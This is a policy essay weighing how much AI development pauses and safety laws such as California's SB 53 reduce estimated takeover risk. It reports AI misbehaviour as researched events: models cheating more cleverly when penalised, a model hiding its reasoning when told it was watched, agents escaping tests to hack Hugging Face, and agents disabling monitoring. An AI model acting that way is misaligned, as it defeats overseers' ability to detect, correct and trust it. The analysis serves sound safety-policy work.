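Alignment research is the most obvious use of extra time, but its results are the hardest to predict. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026), who helped invent the main technique for training chatbots on human feedback, warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. If a method doesn't work, spending an extra month on it will do very little to reduce risk.

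Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks a few months would probably not be enough, and gives several reasons in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Researchers normally improve a technology by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong, but an AI that understood its situation could hide its faults until it no longer needed to. Developers would also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training runs with a different design. Safer methods may be slower too. Each delay could be short, but together they come to much more than a few months.

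Security work is easier to plan, because engineers know much of what they have to build. But its benefits can arrive all at once. A company that has secured nine of the ten ways into its systems may be hardly any safer from a foreign intelligence service, which needs only the tenth. So the last month of a security project can add more protection than all the earlier months combined. Similarly, a bill protects nobody until it takes effect, so a delay that ends a week before then gains no protection from it.

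People can also use the extra time to test AI systems and learn whether they need more. Bostrom models this with a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 95% chance of causing a catastrophe passes 5% of the time, and one with a 5% chance passes 95% of the time, so a single pass is strong evidence that a system is the safer of the two. But a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a pass is only weak evidence for the lower risk. In Bostrom's model, basing the length of the pause on test results works better than fixing a date beforehand.

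Extra time for safety testing does little to reduce risk if the model recognises the tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time. When testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The pause may well have improved OpenAI's security, but it didn't establish whether Astra was safe, and a pause twice as long with the same tests probably wouldn't have either.

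### Why a late month is usually worth more

Safety researchers can do more once they have the dangerous system than while they are guessing what it will look like. Bostrom bases a model of timing on this. Before the system exists, researchers study weaker ones and develop theories, and the risk falls at a moderate rate. When it arrives, they get a "safety windfall" of weeks or months in which they can examine it, adjust it, and use its abilities to help with the work. Progress stays fast for about another year, slows for several years to roughly the rate before the system existed, and finally becomes very slow because researchers have solved the easier problems.

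To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the risk is 50%. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year before the system exists, a month of delay lowers the risk by about 0.4 percentage points. If it removes a tenth each month during the windfall, once the system exists, the first month lowers the risk by 5 points. Bostrom concludes that small changes in the length of a late pause probably matter more than equally small changes in when the system arrives, and that in some cases it would be best to hurry through the early stage and pause at the end.

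That second conclusion depends partly on values. In his paper, Bostrom considers only people alive now, many of whom will die of disease and old age waiting for an AI that could cure them, so his approach favours short pauses. Häggström calls the paper accelerationist and finds the position abhorrent in present circumstances. But someone who rejects Bostrom's way of weighing lives can still accept that safety research speeds up once there is a real system to study.

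The AI Futures Project considers an extra month more valuable late in AI development, because AI can help with safety research by then and because going too fast is more dangerous at that stage. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a human. A month would give each of them more than eight years of thinking. Kokotajlo says human researchers alone would probably not solve alignment even in a decade, but such an AI workforce could plausibly solve it in a few years.

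All this assumes that the AI researchers are honest. If they are secretly working against their developers, a late pause gives each of them eight years to do so. It also assumes that the windfall is real. Nobody has yet had the system to study, and the Astra tests suggest that more capable models can be harder to examine, which would make the windfall smaller.

An extra month is usually worth more late than early. But an early month is worth more for work that doesn't need the newest model, such as writing laws and securing data centers, because that work has to be finished before a late pause begins.

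### How much estimates of takeover risk fall with delay

Nobody can measure the chance of AI takeover, so the figures are judgements by people who have long studied the question. In August, the AI Futures Project published proposals for pacing American developers, with an example that puts the chance of irreversible takeover at 75% if AI development continues at full speed for the year and a half after AI fully automates programming. In the example, strong domestic regulation, with outside assessors checking that each company stays below a set level of risk, lowers the chance to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. The project says it is highly uncertain and offers the numbers only as an example.

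A year's slowdown, about the most that the US could manage alone, would stretch this dangerous period from 18 months to about 30. If the risk were spread evenly, 75% over 18 months would mean about 7.4% a month. If companies kept working the same way and the monthly risk didn't change, the total over 30 months would rise to 90%. For the total to fall to 40%, the monthly risk has to fall to 1.7%, or by more than three-quarters. So the example assumes that companies use the extra year to work much more safely.

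*AI 2040*, a group of scenarios that the project published in July, gives more detailed estimates. These are Eli Lifland's median judgements for each course of action if somebody attempts it from early 2029, and Hamamoto (2026) reproduces them in *What Is AI 2040?*. The table converts Lifland's chances of avoiding takeover into chances of takeover, and the last column compares each row with the one above it.

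| Course of action | Time from automated programming to AI capable of takeover | Chance of takeover | Points removed per extra month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race at nearly full speed | about 12 months | 75% | |
| The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | about 13 months | 60% | about 12 |
| Domestic regulation | about 18 months | 55% | about 1 |
| Verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 0.5 |

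Time alone can't explain the 12 points a month in the second row. Lifland presumably expects a company that gives up part of its lead for safety to behave better in other ways than one that races. The rows also differ in how much safety work gets done. The international slowdown lasts six times as long as the race, but it includes a million years of work by safety researchers instead of 200, and 200,000 times as much computing power for safety. Most of the fall from 75% to 28% may come from this additional work, though much of that work would be impossible without the extra years.

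After the second row, each extra month seems to help less, as in Bostrom's model. This is weak evidence, since Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise figures. The authors also disagree widely about the level of risk. Kokotajlo puts the chance of takeover in a full-speed race at 90%, while Ryan Greenblatt, another co-author, puts it at 45%. If the leading company spends some of its lead on safety, Kokotajlo's estimate is roughly 70% and Greenblatt's is about 20%. The two pairs of estimates rest on somewhat different assumptions, so they aren't exactly comparable. Still, Kokotajlo and Greenblatt differ by 45 points or more on the level of risk, but by only about five on how much this measure would reduce it (20 points against 25).

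Christiano, who is not part of the project, thinks that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would carry roughly a 50% chance of takeover. He expects the risk to stay exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses, but doesn't estimate how much a month of delay would reduce it.

### What a month is worth in percentage points

The fall from 75% to 40% in the AI Futures Project's example comes to about 3 percentage points a month when spread over the 12 months or so that domestic regulation could gain. Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* give a similar rate for domestic regulation as a whole, 20 points for six extra months. Both figures come from the same small group, so one doesn't confirm the other.

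Such a rate converts the net delays from Anthropic's measures and the proposed law into changes in risk. The table also shows a lower rate of 1 point a month, which is what regulation adds in Lifland's figures when the leading company is already being careful.

| Measure | Net delay | Fall in risk at 1 point a month | Fall in risk at 3 points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2.5 days | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
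| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if it continues | 2 weeks | 0.5 points | 1.3 points |
| A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 2 points | 6 points |

These numbers are rough, and can do little more than distinguish a tenth of a point from several points. The value of a single month can also differ a lot from the average over a year. If each month removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, the first month lowers it by 3.8 points and the twelfth by 2.2. If half of the gain comes in the first two months, as a large windfall would imply, those months lower it by almost 9 points each and the others by less than 2 each. Someone who thinks that safety work only helps once it is finished would expect most of the gain at the end.

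The 35 points also include benefits unrelated to the extra time. Under the proposed regulation, a company that caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself would have to stop using the model until it had a good remedy. Companies would also have reason to choose designs whose reasoning humans can read, even if these cost more to run. A waiting period alone requires none of this. If half of the improvement comes from such safeguards, each extra month is worth about 1.5 points, and two months are worth 3 points instead of 6.

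The value of a delay also depends on when it happens. Most of the delay from a waiting period comes late, so an average rate probably undervalues it. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining delays the company by a few days now, when a day of delay is probably worth less.

However, the 2.5 days don't include the security benefit of having no new model to steal until better protection is ready. That benefit depends on whether Anthropic finishes the protection, and the points-per-month method can't estimate it.

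Finally, the inputs are rough. Hamamoto reports that Lifland's estimate of the chance of takeover when the leading company spends some of its lead on safety is 60% in the comparison of plans and about 50% in the main document. The wording of the question may explain the difference, but the 10-point gap is larger than the estimated effect of a two-month delay. Every figure also rests on the assumption that no rival builds the dangerous system on the original date, so the table may greatly overstate the benefit of Anthropic's own delays.

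### Whether a few months can matter at all

If the problem takes decades to solve, two extra months achieve nothing, so the harshest critics of short delays are people who expect it to take that long. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a worldwide ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Bostrom, the two still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, and suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help people do it safely.

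But this requires near-certainty that the work will take that long. Someone who sees even a one-in-five chance that researchers could solve the problem in a few years should value extra months about a fifth as much as an optimist would. The main reason to expect a solution that soon is Kokotajlo's fast AI workforce, and people who think the AI researchers would deceive us have good reason to discount it.

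Short delays matter most to people whose risk estimates are in the middle. Someone who thinks a year of careful slowdown would lower the risk from 99% to 97% expects each month to lower it by about 0.2 percentage points, and someone who expects a fall from 5% to 2% gets a similar figure. People with very different estimates of the risk can therefore agree that a short delay does little. Each month makes a large difference only if the risk is high and a year's work can lower it substantially, as in the AI Futures Project's example.

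*AI 2040* partly accepts Nora Belrose's objection that a pause also stops developers from learning how to make AI safe. It is sympathetic to an indefinite halt and says one might even be better than its own plan. But it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so, and it argues that alignment researchers would have less to work with while capabilities stood still. By the time the race resumed, they would have made less progress on safety than under a slow, supervised advance.

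The argument is stronger against a total halt than against a pause in training. Rodriguez points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models, people could still use the current ones and researchers could still study them. Developers would still learn most of what they now learn from real use. But they would not learn about problems that appear only in stronger models, and those problems may matter most.

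People can also learn from mistakes only if they notice and survive them. OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July and people found out, so researchers could study what had happened. Christiano says the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles or try to seize full control. If agents did, there might be no one left in a position to use what they had learned.

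### Pausing now or later

Even if extra time is worth more later, Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now rather than carry on and stop just before AI becomes dangerous. They would go slower until they and governments have the security, oversight and risk management to slow down again later. He thinks a swarm of AI models could get out of control and overthrow a government as early as next year.

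Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reproduces the central argument. Christiano thinks that if a company built a very powerful AI today and held it back for safety, there would be a good chance that someone would steal or leak the model or the methods for building it. A pause at that point, when it would be most valuable, would then fail because other people would already have the technology. Christiano also doubts that current risk assessment methods would show anyone when to stop. The main value of an early pause is therefore that it makes a later pause possible.

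Companies can improve security without pausing, so the argument for a delay depends on how long those improvements take. If dangerous AI is a year away and good security takes six months, a company will be ready in time without slowing down. If good security takes eighteen months, the company needs a delay of at least six months. Christiano's estimates of when the danger begins are among the earliest from a serious researcher, and they make the second case much more likely. Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that he had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if it arrived in 2027.

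Ege Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Patel hosted a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo in November. He reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep speeding up AI research for long on a fixed supply of chips, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Patel subtitled the episode with a line from the conversation: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake."

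Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not very far apart, and the arithmetic supports them. Suppose, using invented values, that a month's pause is worth 3 points if the dangerous stage is near and 0.3 if it is far away. A month now is then worth about 0.8 points on average at a 20% chance that the stage is near, and about 1.7 at a 50% chance. That twofold difference doesn't seem enough by itself to make a pause right for one of them and wrong for the other. How much of the American lead a pause uses up matters more, and someone with Erdil's view of the timing has good reason to save that lead for later.

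The same question about timing applies to the 2023 letter, whose call for a pause Amodei considers premature. The late-month argument supports him on alignment research. A six-month pause in 2023 would have left researchers studying GPT-4, which couldn't do anything like what OpenAI's agents did this July. But if governments and security engineers had used those six months well, Christiano might have less reason to ask for a pause now. It is doubtful that they would have, since few people outside the field saw any urgency at the time.

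The AI Futures Project would start slowing development aggressively at roughly the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. When the proposal was published in August, its members' median dates for this point ranged from 2027 to 2030. Starting later would leave more of the American lead for the most valuable months, but people would have to recognise the right moment. The forecasters worry that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached that point, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. Starting a pause six months too early wastes some of its value, but starting even a month too late may waste all of it. Because the date is uncertain by several years, it makes sense to start somewhat earlier than the best guess.

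## Measuring rules that add safeguards without causing delay

Most AI laws in force in 2026 require companies to publish safety plans, assess their models or report accidents, but don't slow development. Because these rules cause no delay, they can't be judged by points of risk per month of delay. Their value depends on how many failures they stop that nobody would have stopped without them.

### From ways of failing to a percentage

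The estimate begins with a list of the ways harm could happen. Criminals could misuse a model after its release, spies could steal it, or it could get out of control inside the company before any customer has seen it. For each of these, three numbers give the effect of a rule:

**share of the risk removed = coverage × catch rate × (1 − overlap)**

Coverage is the share of the risk that comes from developers and activities the rule applies to. The catch rate is the share of covered failures that the rule would stop. Overlap is the share of those failures that existing checks would have stopped anyway, so it corresponds to replacement for delays.

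Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 10%. A check that stops 30% of failures would lower it to 7%. If a rule requires the check for only half of the developers, and they are as risky as the rest, the risk falls only to 8.5%. If those companies would have caught 80% of the same failures without the rule, only a fifth of the 1.5-point drop is due to the rule. The rule therefore lowers the risk by 0.3 points, which is 3% of the original risk rather than 30%.

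It is easy to subtract the overlap twice. If the 10% already accounts for everything the companies will do on their own, it excludes the failures they would catch. The catch rate then has to cover only failures that get past the companies' own checks, and the overlap is zero.

Doing the sum separately for each kind of harm also matters. If 3 of the 10 points come from misuse of released models, 2 from theft and 5 from models that get out of control inside the company, a test before release that stops 30% of misuse removes only 0.9 points, because it comes too late for the other two. A security rule might stop most criminals who try to steal a model but hardly any foreign intelligence services, so theft needs a separate catch rate for each group.

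Disclosure rules are the hardest to measure this way, since publishing a fact doesn't prevent harm by itself. Someone has to act on it, such as by fixing the fault, suing the company or passing a law. Audits also work indirectly, raising the catch rate of a company's own tests by showing whether staff ran them properly.

### When checks fail together

Companies usually rely on several checks at once. If each check misses 30% of failures, two together miss 9% and three miss 2.7%. These figures hold only if the checks fail for unrelated reasons.

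Suppose instead that one failure in ten gets past every check, perhaps because the model can tell a test from real use, and that the checks miss the remaining failures independently. Each check still misses 30% overall, but three together let through 11%, about four times as many as if all misses were independent. A fourth check of the same sort would only lower this to 10.2%, so the money would be better spent on a check that works differently.

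Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. The models were running without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have, as is normal in such tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests, so the incidents look more like one repeated failure than four separate ones.

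Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for these incidents and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which staff came across in August while collecting material for an outside check by METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but a review by people or an unrelated model would be more so, because a model may share the blind spots of the model it is checking.

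The problem is worse if the model can interfere with the check. OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such monitoring could catch most ordinary mistakes but almost nothing done by a model that is trying to avoid detection.

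### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that it applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These larger companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), they must also send the state an assessment of the risks from using their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The assessments cover internal use, so the law at least reaches models that a rule applying only to released models would miss.

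Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers. According to another law firm, McGuireWoods (2025), only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company with the extra duties, a single maximum penalty would be 0.2% of a year's revenue.

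The definitions cover today's leading American companies well but leave two obvious gaps. A developer that distils a leading model into a smaller one may stay below the computing threshold. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could also train a very dangerous model and escape the extra duties. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, which may help if the legislature acts on them.

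The catch rate is probably low, because a company can obey every reporting rule and still release a dangerous model. The reporting rules also cover only certain incidents. According to National Law Review, SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it results in death or injury, and deception by a model if it defeats the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In July, OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but no injuries were reported, so it is debatable whether SB 53 required a report.

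Companies already do much of what such rules would require. Zvi Mowshowitz, responding to Amodei's November essay, points out that the major companies already test their models before release and that not doing so "would be insane". Mowshowitz adds that third-party testing has become normal too. A law can make less careful companies do the same, but Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

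Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that SB 53 covers 80% of the risk, stops 10% of the failures it covers, and overlaps by 75% with what companies do anyway. It would then remove 2% of the risk, lowering it from 10% to 9.8%. That is about as much as the higher estimate for Anthropic's six-week delay. We know least about the share of failures the law would stop. If that share were 1%, the law would lower the risk by 0.02 percentage points, and if it were 30%, by 0.6 points.

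#### What companies changed

The clearest change so far is in paperwork. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, called the new document weaker and said it contains nothing binding about the use of models inside the company. Mowshowitz recounts that Amodei defended the new document as necessary for flexibility and said Anthropic had argued for a stronger law than the one California passed.

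Both could be right. The episode shows that if the state can fine a company for breaking its published promises, the company has a reason to promise less. The law may then replace an ambitious voluntary policy with a weaker one that the company must follow. That is still worth something, because a company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it likes, as Anthropic did in February.

#### The suit against OpenAI

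In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both are much older than SB 53. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the risky practices, which could cost the company far more than a $1 million penalty.

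The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. The office opened a formal investigation in September and issued a subpoena. The complaint says OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). If this is accurate, a transparency law that had been in force for eleven months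 had not given the state the facts it wanted about the best-known AI accident of the year.

The complaint also relies on things OpenAI chose to publish, including its October report about agents disabling monitoring. These disclosures helped the state, but other companies may conclude that publishing bad news gets them sued, which is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory for everyone.

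### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, so any effect it has had so far has come through anticipation. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes an Illinois law that requires yearly independent audits from 2028. An audit requirement goes further than requiring plans and incident reports, because someone must check whether companies follow their plans.

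RAISE changes little for a company that already obeys SB 53, so its effect should be much smaller than SB 53's. It might serve as a backup if California's law were weakened. However, the most likely threat to SB 53 is a federal law overriding state AI rules, which would probably remove both laws.

The European Union's AI Act covers more developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to anyone who puts such a model on the European market, including Chinese companies. They mostly don't cover models that a company keeps for its own research.

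| Law | Developers covered | Start | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | over 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | large frontier developers | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| AI Act (EU), largest models | over 10^25 operations, on the EU market | duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

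The EU wrote a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. Most of the leading American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. It is hard to tell what any of them changed because of the code, since several already had safety frameworks much like the one it asks for. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models only in August 2026, and four months is too short to judge how it will use that power. The threat is more serious than California's, because for any company with the extra duties, a fine of 3% of turnover would be at least 15 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

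### The federal bills and the eighteen-month gap

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as roughly what the Trump administration already does, so the Act's overlap with current practice is high while that continues.

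The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow, so the bill could also cause delay.

Most of the bill would take effect only 18 months after passage. If it passes in six months and the danger is spread evenly over the next three years, those provisions would cover only a third of the danger, and the 0.3 points in the worked example would become 0.1. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, the rate Anthropic reports, it would grow about 20-fold during the 18-month wait.

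The power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, and could be the most valuable part of the bill in its first year and a half. But the government's own evaluators would not yet be in place, so the Commerce Secretary would have to rely on warnings from companies, private auditors or whistleblowers. Some auditors may be in place by then, since a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire them.

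The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill Anthropic has circulated, under which a model could be blocked only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. Even then, the Commerce Department could only ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has done that much damage.

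The draft's grounds for blocking a model are narrower than what Amodei asked for in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block any that posed unacceptable risks in four areas. The draft omits the fourth, automated AI research, which is the route to disaster that worries many forecasters most. This is an early draft and may change.

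None of these proposals is law, so the estimated effect of each has to be multiplied by its chance of passing. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Wiblin expects narrower measures to do better, such as requiring companies to stop China from stealing their models before they train stronger ones. Such a rule could have low overlap with what companies would do anyway because, although they have commercial reasons to protect their models, they wouldn't bear most of the harm if a stolen one caused a disaster.

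### Are safeguards lowering the risk now?

Some of the best evidence comes from outside reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering the company's models up to July. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. It had called the risk "very low" in its previous report, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

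Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

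METR's review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. METR has good reason to be exacting about safety, but it agreed with the company's overall conclusion, so its criticism is hard to attribute to hostility.

The reason for the low risk matters because limited capability protects less as models improve. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that safeguards fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.05%. If the 1% rises to 50% as models improve, and nothing else changes, the risk is 2.5%, or 50 times as high. Until then, a company could truthfully report low risk without changing its safeguards.

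Anthropic's own argument also depends partly on evidence that may not be independent. Its report concludes that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely", based on four claims that are each worded only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, but that case is much weaker if one mistake could undermine them all. Anthropic may, for example, be underestimating how often models recognise tests, a possibility the report lists among its limitations. If the worst kind of misalignment did exist, Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

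The evidence is better for safeguards against misuse. Amodei says that Anthropic has blocked potential attempts to use its models for biological weapons, and that its filters are strict enough for biologists to joke about them. Yet the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's filters for biological and chemical weapons that nobody there had noticed earlier. If a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests when it is on, but is off for eleven months of the year, it stops only about 8% over the year. Estimates of how many dangerous requests a safeguard stops should therefore account for how often it is running, as well as how it performs in tests.

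In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of AI dangerously speeding up AI research was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold, revised it in the August report, and decides whether a model has reached it, so an outside reviewer who can publicly disagree is a real addition.

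Outsiders still have to take much of this on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a large amount of private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had been made, but readers can't check most of the reasons for those conclusions. Voluntary reviews also cover only the companies that agree to them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer.

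### Do companies follow their own rules?

Studies of company safety frameworks mostly grade what the companies have written. In July 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% if a document didn't mention a measure to 100% for exemplary use of it. It found that even Anthropic was far from strong risk management, and that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind since the previous round (Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025)). DeepMind objected that the scores left out some of its safety work. The scores can also overstate a company's safety, because a company can raise its score by improving only the document.

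Evidence about what companies do comes from single cases and is mixed. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6 Astra without a clear verdict from its testers. Anthropic withheld Mythos, but it had loosened its policy two months earlier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". If that is right, we would learn little from checking whether Anthropic complies, since the company can change the plan at any time.

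David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned this autumn and argued that the problem is the companies' culture, which lies deeper than specific rules or laws (Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Culture is another reason why safeguards fail together. A careless company lowers the catch rate of every rule at once, because its staff run the tests, write the reports and decide what counts as an incident. Outside evaluators are the main exception, if they can check for themselves.

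### Reading thin evidence

This evidence could mean that the rules do very little. They mostly require what leading companies already did, the fines are small, and the state had to turn to older laws after the most serious accident. METR attributes the low risk only in small part to safeguards. If this reading is right, SB 53 deserves about 0.02 points, the bottom of its range.

The other reading is that the rules are valuable in rare cases and for the information they produce. Amodei supported transparency laws in 2025 for the information, when nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Companies would report what they found, and legislators could then write precise rules. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough to require testing by law. The reports have produced some of this information. For example, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights a case in the August report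 where AI agents had access to sensitive resources with no monitoring or restrictions.

Information can be worth as much as a direct safeguard even if it is seldom useful. Suppose a yearly audit has a one-in-twenty chance of showing that the danger is far greater than people thought. If companies or governments act on half of such warnings, and acting lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, the audit lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points on average, though it would look like a waste of money in nineteen years out of twenty. The audit is worth nothing if nobody has the power or the will to act on its warnings.

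A year without a catastrophe would not show which reading is right. If the chance of a catastrophe were 2% a year and the rules halved it, the chance of a year without one would rise only from 98% to 99%. Near misses are more common and would be a better guide, though stricter reporting raises the number recorded even when companies are getting safer. California will start publishing yearly summaries of reported incidents in 2027. The summaries will not name companies, so outsiders will not be able to see whether those with the best safeguards have fewer incidents.

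## Whether a partial measure leads to stronger ones or takes their place

A transparency law like California's SB 53 might directly lower the risk of disaster by about 0.2 percentage points. But it also changes the odds that legislators will later pass something stronger, and that can easily matter more than the direct effect:

**total effect = direct effect + change in the chance of a stronger measure × effect of the stronger measure**

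Suppose a strong federal law would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, roughly what Lifland expects from domestic regulation. If the weak law raises the chance of passing the strong one by one percentage point, its value doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 points. But if it lowers that chance by two points, the weak law increases the risk overall.

Nobody can detect a one-percentage-point change in the chance that Congress passes a bill. The best anyone can do is work out how a small measure might help or hinder a larger one, and look at what followed similar measures in the past.

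### How one measure affects the next

Legislators find it easier to require something that companies already do. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, noticed this in policy discussions, where officials cared enormously about whether a safety practice was feasible without holding back the industry (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). A company that adopts the practice voluntarily shows that it is feasible. Amodei describes Anthropic's own recent steps, including the 14-day waiting period, as a demonstration of principles he wants in law. But a precedent can also make people aim too low. After a voluntary wait of 14 days, a legal wait of 60 days sounds bold, although the AI Futures Project has suggested nine months.

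Weak rules can also build the institutions that strong rules need. The AI Futures Project recommends that the US government start with the limits that are easiest to enforce, which auditors would learn on, and work toward better ones that require more skill to audit. The government would then extend these limits into an international agreement if it can. The project also warns that a badly run system of risk assessments could take the place of cruder limits that are harder to game.

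A measure can also influence rivals directly. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and admits that it works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by leading. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence, which is a poor trade if the best practices are still far from good enough.

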